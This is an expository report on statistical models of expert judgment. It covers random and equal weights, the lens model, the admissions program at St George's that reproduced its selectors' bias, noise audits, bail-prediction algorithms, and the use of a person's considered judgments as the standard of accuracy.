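Kaufmann and Wittmann give a second estimate of the average gain, .23, after correcting for measurement error and similar flaws in the studies. Such corrections are reasonable because a student's recorded grades, for example, measure her performance imperfectly, which lowers every correlation with them. The correction is the same as for an unreliable judge, except that the analyst divides by the square root of the record's reliability. If grades have a reliability of .81, a validity gain of .07 becomes .07/.90, or about .08.

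This kind of correction cannot by itself turn .07 into .23, because that would require a criterion with a reliability of about .09, meaning grades that were almost pure noise. Most of the increase must come from something else, most likely the way Kaufmann and Wittmann calculated the figure. For the .07, they calculated the gain in each task and then averaged the gains. For the .23, they took corrected values of G, Re and the other components of the lens model equation from an earlier meta-analysis and calculated the gain from those. Multiplying averaged components generally gives a different result from averaging the products for each task, and multiplication can also compound errors in the corrections.

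The figures for experts and novices suggest that the second procedure is unstable. Even before correction, it gives a gain of .13 for experts and .02 for novices, nearly the reverse of the task-by-task averages for largely the same studies. After correction, the gains are .22 and .17. It would be unwise to conclude from these figures that experts benefit more.

The two estimates also rest on different sets of studies. Only 31 of the 35 reported enough detail for the correction, which left 44 tasks and 1,007 models. Kaufmann and Wittmann therefore say the estimates are not directly comparable, although they consider the corrected one more accurate. For someone deciding whether to use a model, .07 is the better guide, because it is the improvement researchers measured against the outcomes they had.

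### A preregistered test with 1,440 people

The reviews depend on what researchers chose to publish and how they analysed it. Hardy and colleagues avoided both problems by registering their hypotheses and analyses before running the experiment. They recruited 1,440 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The participants had no special knowledge and made their judgments quickly. They were each paid $1.50 and spent about 12 minutes on the experiment.

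Each participant predicted the average daily high temperature in each month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half the participants worked unaided. The others could choose a large American city before each set of predictions and see a curve of its temperatures. Nobody received feedback.

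Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 predictions for a city, with the month as the only cue, and compared the curve with the real temperatures. Using the curve in place of the person's own predictions reduced the average error by 0.75°F for unaided participants, from 16.1°F, and by 0.63°F for assisted participants, from 12.7°F. Both reductions are about 5%, and with so many people, neither is plausibly due to chance.

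The benefit of modelling grew with the difficulty of the task. It was largest for southern cities, smaller for other foreign cities, and not clearly different from zero for American ones. Judging by the reported averages, modelling cut assisted participants' error by about 1.3°F for southern cities and 0.7°F for other foreign cities, and raised it by 0.1°F for American ones. Showing people the temperatures of an American city helped more on the easier task, reducing the error by 4.8°F for American cities and 2°F for southern ones. It reduced the error more than modelling did in all three groups, though the gap narrowed as the task became harder.

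Goldberg fitted equations to ratings of some patients and tested them on others, whereas Hardy and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each set of 12 predictions and used it to correct those same predictions. Replacing each month's prediction with the average of the person's predictions for the months before and after it was much simpler and worked about as well. Both methods depend on the analyst knowing that temperatures change gradually through the year, which is knowledge about the world rather than about the participant. If a person predicts 85°F for June, 70°F for July and 86°F for August, the July figure is almost certainly a mistake, and either method will raise it. People probably make fewer such mistakes for a city whose climate they know fairly well, and smoothing can also flatten a real summer peak.

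## Random and equal weights in place of the judge's own

Much of the accuracy of a model of a judge may come from something other than the judge, as with the smoothing of the temperature predictions. In his 1972 paper, Dawes wrote "I was wrong" after quoting his own first explanation, that a model is accurate because it leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom.

He had begun to wonder whether any weights would do as well as an expert's, as long as they pointed in the right direction. To find out, he asked a research assistant to write a program that chose weights at random. The researchers standardised the cues (rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and reversed some of them so that a higher value always pointed to a higher value of the criterion. For each cue, the program drew a number from a bell-shaped distribution, dropped any minus sign, and used the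 result as the weight. A cue could therefore count for a lot or for almost nothing, but never in the wrong direction. The program produced 10,000 such formulas for each set of data.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes reported these validities in 1979. The figures for judges, their models and random weights are averages.

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Optimal weights |
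|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Worth of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Random weights did better than the models of the judges in three rows and worse in two, so they did about as well overall. Equal weights did better than the models in all five.

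The five rows contain less evidence than they seem to. The Illinois and Oregon judges predicted the grades of the same 90 students. The admissions committee kept changing its rating scale, so its correlation of .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students and has a standard error of about .2. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated "worth" from a formula that treated size, shape and colour identically, so equal weights were bound to be the best.

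Still, the earlier argument has a gap, because a model can be more accurate than the judge without preserving the judge's expertise. A model of a judge and a random formula are both perfectly consistent, and removing noise can make either more accurate than the judge. Any difference in validity between them must come from their weights. To show that the model also preserves the judge's expertise, a researcher has to show that the judge's weights are better than weights from some other source.

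Formulas with random or equal weights are improper linear models, as are models of judges. Dawes gives an example with no expert judge, predicting how happy a couple are from how often they make love minus how often they argue. Among 27 people in Oregon who kept a record, this difference correlated .40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither count alone was a significant predictor. Among 28 couples in Texas, the correlation was .81, perhaps because people there rated their happiness after keeping the record instead of before.

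### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose the best weights for three standardised cues are 3, 2 and 1, and an analyst uses 1, 1 and 1 instead. If the cues are uncorrelated, the covariance between the two sets of scores is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Their variances are 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the correlation between the two sets is 6/√(14 × 3) = .93.

If every pair of cues correlates .5, the covariance rises to 12 and the variances to 25 and 6, which gives a correlation of 12/√(25 × 6) = .98. The two formulas agree more closely because fewer applicants score high on some cues and low on others.

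Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, derived an approximation that covers both cases:

r² ≈ 1 / [1 + v²(1 − α)], with α = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here r is the correlation between the weighted and the equally weighted scores, v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, k is the number of cues and ρ is their average correlation. For weights of 3, 2 and 1, v² is 1/6, so r is .93 when ρ is 0 (α = 0) and .98 when ρ is .5 (α = .75). More cues also raise r. With 20 cues that correlate .2 on average, r² stays above .92 for any v² below .5.

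The validity of equally weighted scores equals r, their correlation with the best-weighted scores, times the validity of the best-weighted scores. This r is G in the lens model equation. If the best weights have a validity of .60, equal weights have a validity of .56 when the cues are uncorrelated and .59 when they correlate .5 with each other.

Larger errors in the weights also do surprisingly little harm. In an example from Dawes's 1972 paper, four uncorrelated cues predict a criterion, and two of them deserve twice the weight of the others. An analyst who doubles the wrong two still gets scores that correlate .80 with those from the best weights. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, because accuracy changes little as the weights move away from their best values.

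Equal weights beat the average random formula for the same reason that Goldberg's composite judge beat the typical clinician. If an analyst averages the scores from thousands of random formulas, the high and low weights on each cue cancel out and leave equal weights.

### Wainer's theorem and its critics

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further than Dawes and argued that someone interested only in prediction will very rarely need unequal weights, even if the correct ones are known. His theorem concerns k uncorrelated, standardised cues whose correct weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75. He calculated that replacing every weight with .5 produces an expected loss of less than k/96 of the variation in the criterion.

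The proof adds up the losses for each cue. Using .5 in place of a correct weight β loses (β − .5)² of the criterion's variance. Over a range of width .5, this loss averages .5²/12, or 1/48. Wainer's 1/96 is half the correct figure because his integral leaves out a factor of 2. Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978.

Rozeboom's objection is more damaging. When cues are uncorrelated, their squared weights sum to the share of the variation they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Weights that average .5 have squares that average more than .25, so four such cues would explain more than 100% of the variation. The theorem therefore applies to three cues at most. With three, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variation and equal weights about 75%. That loss is small, but hardly any outcome in this field is so predictable; the best weights for the students' grades explained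 48%.

Rozeboom also showed that weights can matter even when the average correlation between cues is high. Suppose an admissions file has five cues about ability and five about motivation. Cues of the same kind correlate .6, and cues of different kinds are uncorrelated. If grades depend equally on the five ability cues and not on motivation, the approximation above gives an r of .91 between the best weights and equal weights. The actual figure is .71, because half of the equally weighted score comes from the irrelevant motivation cues.

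He accepted a more modest version of Wainer's claim, that if there are many reasonably similar cues and their weights are already roughly right, refining the weights further is mostly wasted effort. Rounding the weights to whole numbers from 0 to 4 usually makes almost no difference.

### Where equal weights fail

Equal weights depend on giving each cue the right sign. If three uncorrelated cues matter equally and an analyst gives one of them the wrong sign, the correlation between the analyst's scores and those from the best weights falls from 1 to .33. Wainer therefore advised analysts to discard any cue whose direction they do not know.

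Even with the right signs, equal weights can do badly when cues are negatively correlated, meaning that options good on one cue tend to be bad on another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that this correlation is normal when someone has to choose between options. It is easy to prefer an applicant with high test scores and high grades to one who is low on both. The hard choices are between applicants who are each better on one cue, and among those applicants the cues are negatively correlated. In one of McClelland's examples, two cues correlate −.93 and a decision maker's true weights are .75 and .25. Equal weights then account for only 12.4% of the variation in that person's evaluations. With this correlation, using the more important cue alone is better than equal weighting whenever that cue's true weight is above .58.

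Dawes's main practical example of equal weights is a choice of this kind. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker from firing back, while opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets for stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that improved on the existing one in every respect, which the city adopted. But McClelland reports a correlation of −.98 between effectiveness and safety, so different weights could have produced quite different rankings. Equal weights were a reasonable compromise between people who wanted different things, but the city's success with them is poor evidence that weights do not matter.

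Equal weights also do poorly when one cue dominates. If grades depend on only one of ten uncorrelated cues, the equally weighted score correlates .32 with the optimally weighted one. *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* sets out conditions in which people should decide on one cue instead of using more. Libby's bankruptcy data may be such a case. The loan officers classified 74% of the companies correctly and their models 72%, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Regressions achieved 78% on new cases, but the ratio would have an unfair advantage if someone picked it after seeing which companies failed.

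In large samples, an analyst can usually estimate better weights than equal ones. But regression weights, unlike equal weights, vary by chance from sample to sample, so Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. In the grades data, with nine students per cue, equal weights did better, .60 to .57. In the psychiatric data, with 78 patients per cue, regression did better, .46 to .34. By the rough conversion used for Goldberg's results, the psychiatric difference is about six more correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

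Einhorn and Hogarth had already advised against equal weights when a large sample shows that the best weights differ. Wainer disagreed because he thought the loss would be small even then, but in the psychiatric data it was not small. This is probably because psychotic patients tend to score higher on schizophrenia and paranoia but lower on depression, so the depression scale has to be reversed. If badly disturbed patients score high on all three scales, the reversed depression scale correlates negatively with the other two, which is the problem McClelland warned about.

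### Random weights against hiring experts

Dawes and Corrigan reported only the average validity of their random formulas. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, examined the full range of validities, using data on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of job performance.

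Yu and Kuncel drew seven random weights between 0 and .5 and applied them to every candidate, then repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate to imitate a judge with no consistent policy.

| Sample | Experts | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, 231 candidates | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
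| Food retailer, 195 candidates | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for all candidates beat the experts in 77% of the trials at the financial company and in every trial at the retailer. The experts may have had information beyond the seven ratings, including interviews and test profiles, which would make their results look worse.

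The figures for the smaller retail sample are inconsistent. The experts' validity equals the average for weights drawn afresh, so those weights should have outperformed the experts in about half of the trials, but Yu and Kuncel report 8%. The experts' true validity may be nearer .20, which would still be at the bottom of the .20 to .40 range for random weights applied consistently.

These results do not show that the experts weighed the seven qualities almost at random. In the simulation, the fresh weights did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a candidate rated 3 on every quality could score anything from 0 to 10.5. Real experts are very unlikely to differ that much over a plainly average candidate. The experts' figures also pool 23 to 30 assessors per sample, most of whom probably saw few candidates, so differences between assessors count as inconsistency even if each assessor had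 a steady policy.

This study had no models of the experts, so it cannot show whether their own weights would have beaten random ones. *Testing the value of expert insight* (2022) included such models, using assessments from several organisations. Regressions, simple sums and models of the experts all predicted job performance better than the experts did. There was no sign that the average assessor improved the predictions by adapting judgments to the organisation, though assessors often say they adapt them.

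### Does the model preserve expertise?

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding cues and bad at combining them. With Corrigan, he wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". His best evidence is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

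Choosing cues takes skill. If three uncorrelated cues are equally useful and an analyst adds nine useless ones, equal weights lose half of their validity. But the judges in these experiments often didn't choose the cues. The designers of a personality test chose the 11 scores that Goldberg's clinicians used, and researchers chose the ten cues about the Illinois students. Dawes and his assistant also chose the sign of each random weight. The random formulas therefore contained some of the researchers' expertise, and they had an advantage over any judge who was wrong about the direction of a cue.

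However, in 1972 Dawes was not quite ready to give up the "beautiful Pythagorean idea" that a model distils someone's expertise. The ellipse experiment gives this idea some support. Its judges had 11 days of feedback, and their models were clearly better than random weights, at .89 against .84. Among Goldberg's clinicians, the most accurate model had a validity of .43, far above the .34 for equal weights. That clinician may have known a lot about the test. But a few of the 29 sets of weights will be good by luck, and we can't tell how many to expect without knowing how widely the random formulas varied.

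Averaging over many clinicians gives a better test of whether their weights contain knowledge beyond the signs. If they do, averaging should cancel much of the clinicians' personal error and leave weights that beat equal ones. If the clinicians share only the signs, the average should do about as well as equal weights. Goldberg's model of the composite judge had a validity of .33, against .34 for equal weights, so in that task whatever the clinicians had in common predicted no better than the direction of each score. A stronger test would take the signs from the judges themselves and use enough judgments to estimate each person's weights precisely, because a poorly estimated model can lose to equal weights even if the judge's real policy is better.

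This test requires outcome data. An analyst can answer the separate question of whether a model has captured a particular person's policy from that person's judgments alone, but a good overall fit is not enough. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit so easily. Suppose an admissions officer's own weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a model with those weights correlates .80 with her ratings. If the cues correlate .5 with each other, a model with equal weights would correlate .78 with the same ratings. An analyst could hardly tell from the fit whether the model had captured her relative weights or only the direction of each cue's effect.

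The officer's weights and equal weights produce more clearly different scores in files where the cues conflict. If the analyst selects files so that each pair of cues correlates −.4, the correlation between the two sets of scores drops from .98 to .68. Equally weighted scores would then correlate only .54 with her ratings, while a model with her weights would still correlate .80 if she was as consistent as before. If the fitted model predicts her ratings no better than equal weights do on such files, the analyst has learned little more from her ratings than from a short interview about which cues count and in which direction.

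If the model does clearly better, it has captured some of her priorities, whether or not they are good ones. A college that only wants to predict grades may still be better off with equal weights. But equal weights are no use to someone who wants to know what this particular officer would decide. They would give the same answers for the two rheumatologists who worked in the same clinic but followed different policies.

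## Errors the model copies from the judge

A statistical model of an admissions officer's judgments copies her consistent mistakes along with her priorities. Suppose a student will earn a first-year grade of 70 out of 100, and the officer could predict it many times from the same file, forgetting each prediction before making the next. If her predictions averaged 66 with a standard deviation of 3, her bias on this file would be −4, and the scatter around 66 would be noise.

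Each prediction misses by b + e, where b is the bias and e is the noise on that occasion. The squared miss is b² + 2be + e². Since e averages zero over many occasions, the middle term disappears, which leaves

mean squared error = b² + variance of the noise

For this file, her squared bias of 16 plus her noise variance of 9 gives an error of 25. A model that always gave her average prediction of 66 would have an error of 16, all of it bias. If her bias were only −1, such a model would cut the error from 10 to 1. If her bias stayed at −4 but her noise had a standard deviation of 1, the model would cut the error only from 17 to 16.

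The bias can also differ from file to file. An officer who gives too much weight to test scores overrates students with high scores and underrates students with low ones. Her predictions may still be right on average, so an analyst who checks only the average will find no bias. But she would make the same errors if she read the files again, so a regression fitted to her predictions will reproduce those errors along with the sound parts of her policy.

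### The corn judges

Hughes's corn judges agreed substantially with one another about the 500 ears, and his model of a typical judge correlated closely with their ratings. But the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield, according to Armstrong. The judges overrated the length of the ear.

Hughes did not report how accurate the judges themselves were. If a model correlates .9 with some ratings and .2 with yield, the ratings could correlate as much as .61 with yield, but only if everything the model missed in them was insight into yield. Field trials from the same period make this very unlikely. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, compared the visible features of seed ears with the yield of the corn grown from them. Length, weight and number of kernel rows were of no practical use, and only the ear's circumference was significantly related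 to yield.

*Corn and Corn-Growing* (Wallace and Bressman, 1923) describes a longer trial in Ohio, in which the experiment station spent ten years selecting long ears for one strain and short ears for another. The short ears, six or seven inches long, produced almost exactly the same yield as ears of nine or ten inches. Judges also disliked ears with bare tips, but these yielded about as much as perfectly filled ones.

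The judges agreed because they had learned the same ideals. In the 1890s, the men who drew up the first score cards assumed that big ears meant big harvests, as thoughtful farmers had believed for decades. Their ideal ear was ten inches long and seven and a half inches around. Shows attracted hundreds of samples that were almost equally good by the original score card, so from about 1900 judges separated them by "fancy points" such as a rough dent in the kernels, though smooth corn turned out to yield slightly more. Wallace and Bressman remark that anyone could learn the judges' ideals by mixing with them at shows, so a newcomer could learn to agree with the experts without ever measuring yields.

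Cronbach and Gleser described this weakness in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. They were discussing a proposal to have a computer learn, from past assignments, an institution's policy for assigning people. They expected the computer's decisions to be somewhat more valid than those of the people it copied, and less affected by any one judge's peculiarities if several judges set the weights. But if the judges had "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", the computer would weight that information wrongly too.

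### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a model of its selectors to screen real applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes the case. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

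The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities lower scores whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview only because of their sex or race. Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. A government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *st georges medical school*).

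Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was not introducing new bias but "merely reflecting that already in the system". Franglen's test could not have revealed this bias because it compared the program's results with the panel's own gradings. A version that treated women fairly would have agreed less with the panel and so looked worse.

Removing the panel's inconsistency also changed who lost out. Suppose the panel took 5 points off for a foreign name, and its scores for the same applicant varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. An applicant with a foreign name whose record put her 2 points above the cut-off would score, on average, 3 points below it. The panel would still interview her about 27% of the time, but a program that applied the panel's average policy would never interview her. If her record put her 8 points above the cut-off before the deduction, the panel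 would interview her about 73% of the time, and the program would always interview her.

The program had one advantage over the panel, which was that anyone who read it could see the deductions, but few people did. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who knew had failed to report the bias. At the school, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, but this is little reassurance without the corresponding percentages of applicants, which nobody had collected. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form.

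### What a noise audit can find

The selectors at St George's shared a prejudice, but experts also make consistent errors that their colleagues do not share. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, recommend measuring these differences with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, which is the gap between a price of $9,500 and one of $16,700.

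In one study, 208 American federal judges sentenced the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges sentencing the same offender differed by almost four years on average. About half of the variance between judges arose because some were harsher overall, and the other half because they reacted differently to particular cases.

"Noise" has a broader meaning here than earlier in this report. It covers two kinds of inconsistency that the economist Mullainathan describes in American courts: different court judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same court judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Both make a defendant's outcome depend partly on chance. But a court judge whose sentences are always two years longer than her colleagues' has a bias. A model of her removes only the day-to-day variation, so its sentences will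 be two years longer too.

An audit requires no record of outcomes, so an insurer can run one in a few weeks. Without outcomes, though, an audit cannot detect an error that every judge makes, so Hughes's corn judges would have done well in one despite their shared errors.

### Averaging, correcting and refitting

Suppose each judge's error on a case has three independent parts, each with a typical size of 3 points: a misconception that all the judges share, a personal bias, and noise. Each judge then has a mean squared error of 27 (9 + 9 + 9). The next table gives the mean squared error that remains if a model reproduces a judge's regular policy perfectly and different judges' personal biases are unrelated.

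| Source of the judgment | Shared misconception | Personal bias | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Model of one judge | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Average of nine judges | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Model of that average | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Averaging judges reduces personal bias as well as noise, which is one reason Goldberg's composite judge was more accurate than the model of a typical clinician. Neither modelling nor averaging reduces a misconception that all the judges share, so a college that hired 900 officers instead of nine would still have that error.

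An analyst who knows about a misconception can correct the model's weights by hand. Armstrong describes a 1984 study by Werner and colleagues in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. The psychiatrists thought that suspicious patients were dangerous. Suspiciousness had a correlation of .49 with their predictions but only −.03 with the assaults patients actually committed. Forty patients are too few to estimate a full set of weights well. But the standard error of a correlation in a sample of this size is about .16, so the true correlation between suspiciousness and violence is very unlikely to be .49. An analyst could reasonably set the weight on suspiciousness to zero and keep the psychiatrists' other weights.

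When an unwanted cue is correlated with others, it matters whether the analyst removes it before or after fitting the model. Suppose selectors deduct 2 points for each standard deviation on a cue for foreign names, and ignore where applicants went to school. Attendance at a foreign school correlates .6 with the name cue and is unrelated to everything else. If the analyst leaves names out before fitting, the regression gives foreign schools a weight of −1.2, and much of the discrimination continues through that weight. If she includes names, fits the model and then deletes the weight on names, the weight on schools is zero, which is correct because the selectors ignored schools. Deleting the name weight doesn't help if the selectors also marked applicants down for their schools.

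Wallace and Bressman corrected the corn judges' policy in much the same way. In their revised score card, based mainly on yield experiments in Iowa, length counts for only 5 points out of 100, and an ear only needs to be seven inches long. A solid, heavy ear earns 15 points. They also varied the weights by region. In parts of Illinois and Iowa where root rot was common, hard and shiny kernels should count for 15 or 20 points instead of 5, because starchy kernels were more prone to the disease.

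Wallace and Bressman admitted that nobody yet knew how the features of an ear were related to yield, and that most of what determines yield does not show in the ear at all. No choice of weights can make up for a missing cue. Farmers in Woodford County, Illinois, found that planting the seed was a better method. From 1919 to 1921, a contest there grew corn from 120 farmers side by side. Over the three years, the best strain produced 6.6 bushels an acre more than the average and 17.1 more than the worst.

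Fitting a formula to outcomes can remove noise, personal bias and shared misconceptions together, if there are enough outcomes and they are good records of what the organisation cares about. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested this on decisions about whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail, which depend on what a defendant would do if released. They trained an algorithm on how released defendants had behaved. In a simulation, it could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people than the court judges did, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to about 42% without more crime.

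Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the court judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded from this model that a key problem is that court judges treat noise as signal. Court judges see things that are not in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If these were good evidence, the judges' departures from the model's predictions would tend to be wise. The conclusion suggests that most are not, and judgmental bootstrapping works in that situation. A model of the court judges would still repeat any regular mistake they make with the recorded facts, such as giving too much weight to the current charge. An algorithm fitted to outcomes could correct those mistakes too.

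The size of these gains is hard to establish because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The court judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a method that allows for such differences. The analyst starts by assuming that each court judge pursues her own aims and accurately predicts who will fail to appear in court, using the recorded facts and others that only she can see. The analyst concludes that she makes systematic mistakes only if her decisions are inconsistent with that assumption. Tolerating more risk than her colleagues does not count as a mistake.

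### When experts see more than the outcome

Recorded outcomes can be a worse guide than the experts' judgments. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers judge whether a child is at risk and decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The algorithm that already helps them predicts only whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Many children at risk never enter foster care because other help is enough, and the social worker's visit may make the child safer. A formula fitted to removals will count such children as low-risk.

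Outcomes can also be missing for exactly the cases experts are surest about. If call workers never send anyone to investigate a certain kind of report, no one learns what would have happened if they had. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes generally require at least some recorded outcomes for each kind of case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore use the workers' decisions as training labels where the workers seem to agree, and the recorded outcomes elsewhere. Agreement is difficult to measure because only one worker handles each call. To estimate it, they train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then use a technique called influence functions to estimate how much each prediction depends on each worker's past decisions. If the model is confident and its prediction rests on many workers' decisions instead of one or two people's, they infer that the workers would agree.

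They found high-risk cases that the workers took seriously but that the recorded outcomes did not fully capture. For these cases, the combined method significantly improved precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly high-risk. This is a real objection to the advice to fit a formula to outcomes whenever they are available, because twenty call workers who all want to investigate a certain kind of report may have a good reason that foster placement records do not show.

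But the method assumes that consistent experts are right, and the corn judges were consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that agreement may come from shared errors or prejudice, and that the data alone cannot show which unless one assumes the experts care only about the recorded outcome. They suggest checking whether the decisions the method would learn from treat demographic groups differently. This check is inconclusive, since groups may differ in risk. It would have raised concern at St George's if the school had known its applicants' backgrounds, but it would not have helped with corn. Experts' agreement is better evidence if they regularly learn how their cases turn out, or if they reached the same view in different ways.

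Disagreement between judges is also hard to interpret. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that when people label data differently, the reason is often that the case is ambiguous and not that someone made a mistake, and that averaging the labels then discards information about the case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein limit their claim to unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical, which leaves open which judgments those are. Two underwriters at one company should presumably quote the same price. But two court judges may disagree about how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted, and no record of outcomes can show which of them is right. Averaging their decisions produces a compromise that neither may accept. If the aim is to reproduce one person's judgment, her differences from her colleagues are not errors, and her biases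 are consistent departures from what she herself would conclude on reflection.

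## A person's considered verdict as the standard of accuracy

An admissions officer who rates 300 files in a working day spends about a minute and a half on each. Suppose the college wants to know what she would conclude if she spent an hour on each file. Her own considered judgments then replace the students' grades as the criterion. By this standard, a preference is an error only if she would drop it after an hour's thought, even if all her colleagues disagree with it.

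In a 1951 article, the philosopher John Rawls set out conditions for a considered judgment. The judge must have normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for her own prejudices and be able to imagine the interests of everyone affected. She must also have inquired carefully into the facts before judging, have nothing to gain or fear from the answer, and feel certain of it. Rawls also required stability, meaning that competent people at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way. His shorter account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) excludes judgments that people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

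Rawls wanted to use considered judgments as evidence about justice, and critics such as Peter Singer and Richard Brandt asked why anyone's confident convictions should count as evidence. A college that only wants to know what its officer would conclude does not have to answer them. But if she still hesitates over a file after an hour, or gives a different answer a month later, she has no considered judgment of it in Rawls's sense, and an analyst has no standard for scoring a model on that file.

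### The lens model with a new criterion

Suppose an analyst codes two cues from each file, school grades (x₁) and a test score (x₂). Both are standardised and, to keep the arithmetic simple, uncorrelated. The officer's considered rating is

.8x₁ + .6x₂

which has a variance of .64 + .36 = 1. The cues predict this rating perfectly, so Re is 1 and C, the term for knowledge outside the linear model, drops out of the lens model equation. The fast ratings then correlate G × Rs with the considered ones, and a model of the fast ratings correlates G with them. G is now the correlation between her hurried policy and her considered policy.

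Suppose that in her haste she gives grades a weight of .6 and the test .8, because the test score is on the first page. G is .8 × .6 + .6 × .8 = .96. If her linear consistency (Rs) is .70, her fast ratings agree with her considered ones at .67, and the model agrees at .96. The model does better because it removes her inconsistency, and the exchanged weights lower agreement only slightly.

Now suppose haste leads her to ignore grades altogether. G falls to .60, and agreement with her considered ratings is .42 for her fast ratings and .60 for the model. More fast ratings would let the analyst estimate her hurried policy more precisely, but that policy gives no weight to grades, so the model's agreement would still settle at .60.

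Reflection can also bring in facts that are not in the file. Suppose her hour includes a phone call to one of the applicant's teachers, and what she learns accounts for 36% of the variation in her considered ratings, which become

.64x₁ + .48x₂ + .6x₃

where x₃ is the information from the call. Grades and test scores keep their relative weights, but they now predict her considered ratings with an Re of only .80. No weighted sum of the two cues can do better than that.

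| What haste changes | Agreement of her fast ratings | Agreement of the model |
|---|---|---|
| She gives grades .6 and the test .8 | .67 | .96 |
| She ignores grades | .42 | .60 |
| She gives grades .6 and the test .8, and does not phone the teacher | .54 | .77 |

The last row assumes that C is zero. C could be higher if the teacher's letter hints at what the call would reveal, because her fast ratings may reflect the hint while the model misses it. Her fast ratings would be as accurate as the model's if C reached .54.

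Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict people's slow answers using their fast ones. They collected answers to estimation questions (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and verdicts on politicians' claims, and compared several learning algorithms. People did better when they had more time to think and do research. Where the improvement came from research, a model built from the fast answers alone would face the same limit as a model that lacks information its teacher had.

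An analyst who has only fast ratings cannot tell which row of the table applies, because the model correlates .70 with those ratings in every row. The analyst needs some considered ratings as well. Twenty would be enough to distinguish an agreement of .96 from one of .60, but distinguishing .77 from .60 would take about 100. Considered ratings can also show what went wrong. If they rise more steeply with grades than the model's scores do, the officer gives grades too little weight when she hurries. If the model's errors are unrelated to any cue, she probably learned something outside the file.

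Considered ratings contain some noise too, so the officer should repeat a few of them. If the first and second ratings correlate .81, a model that correlated .96 with the stable part of her judgment would correlate only .86 with either set of ratings.

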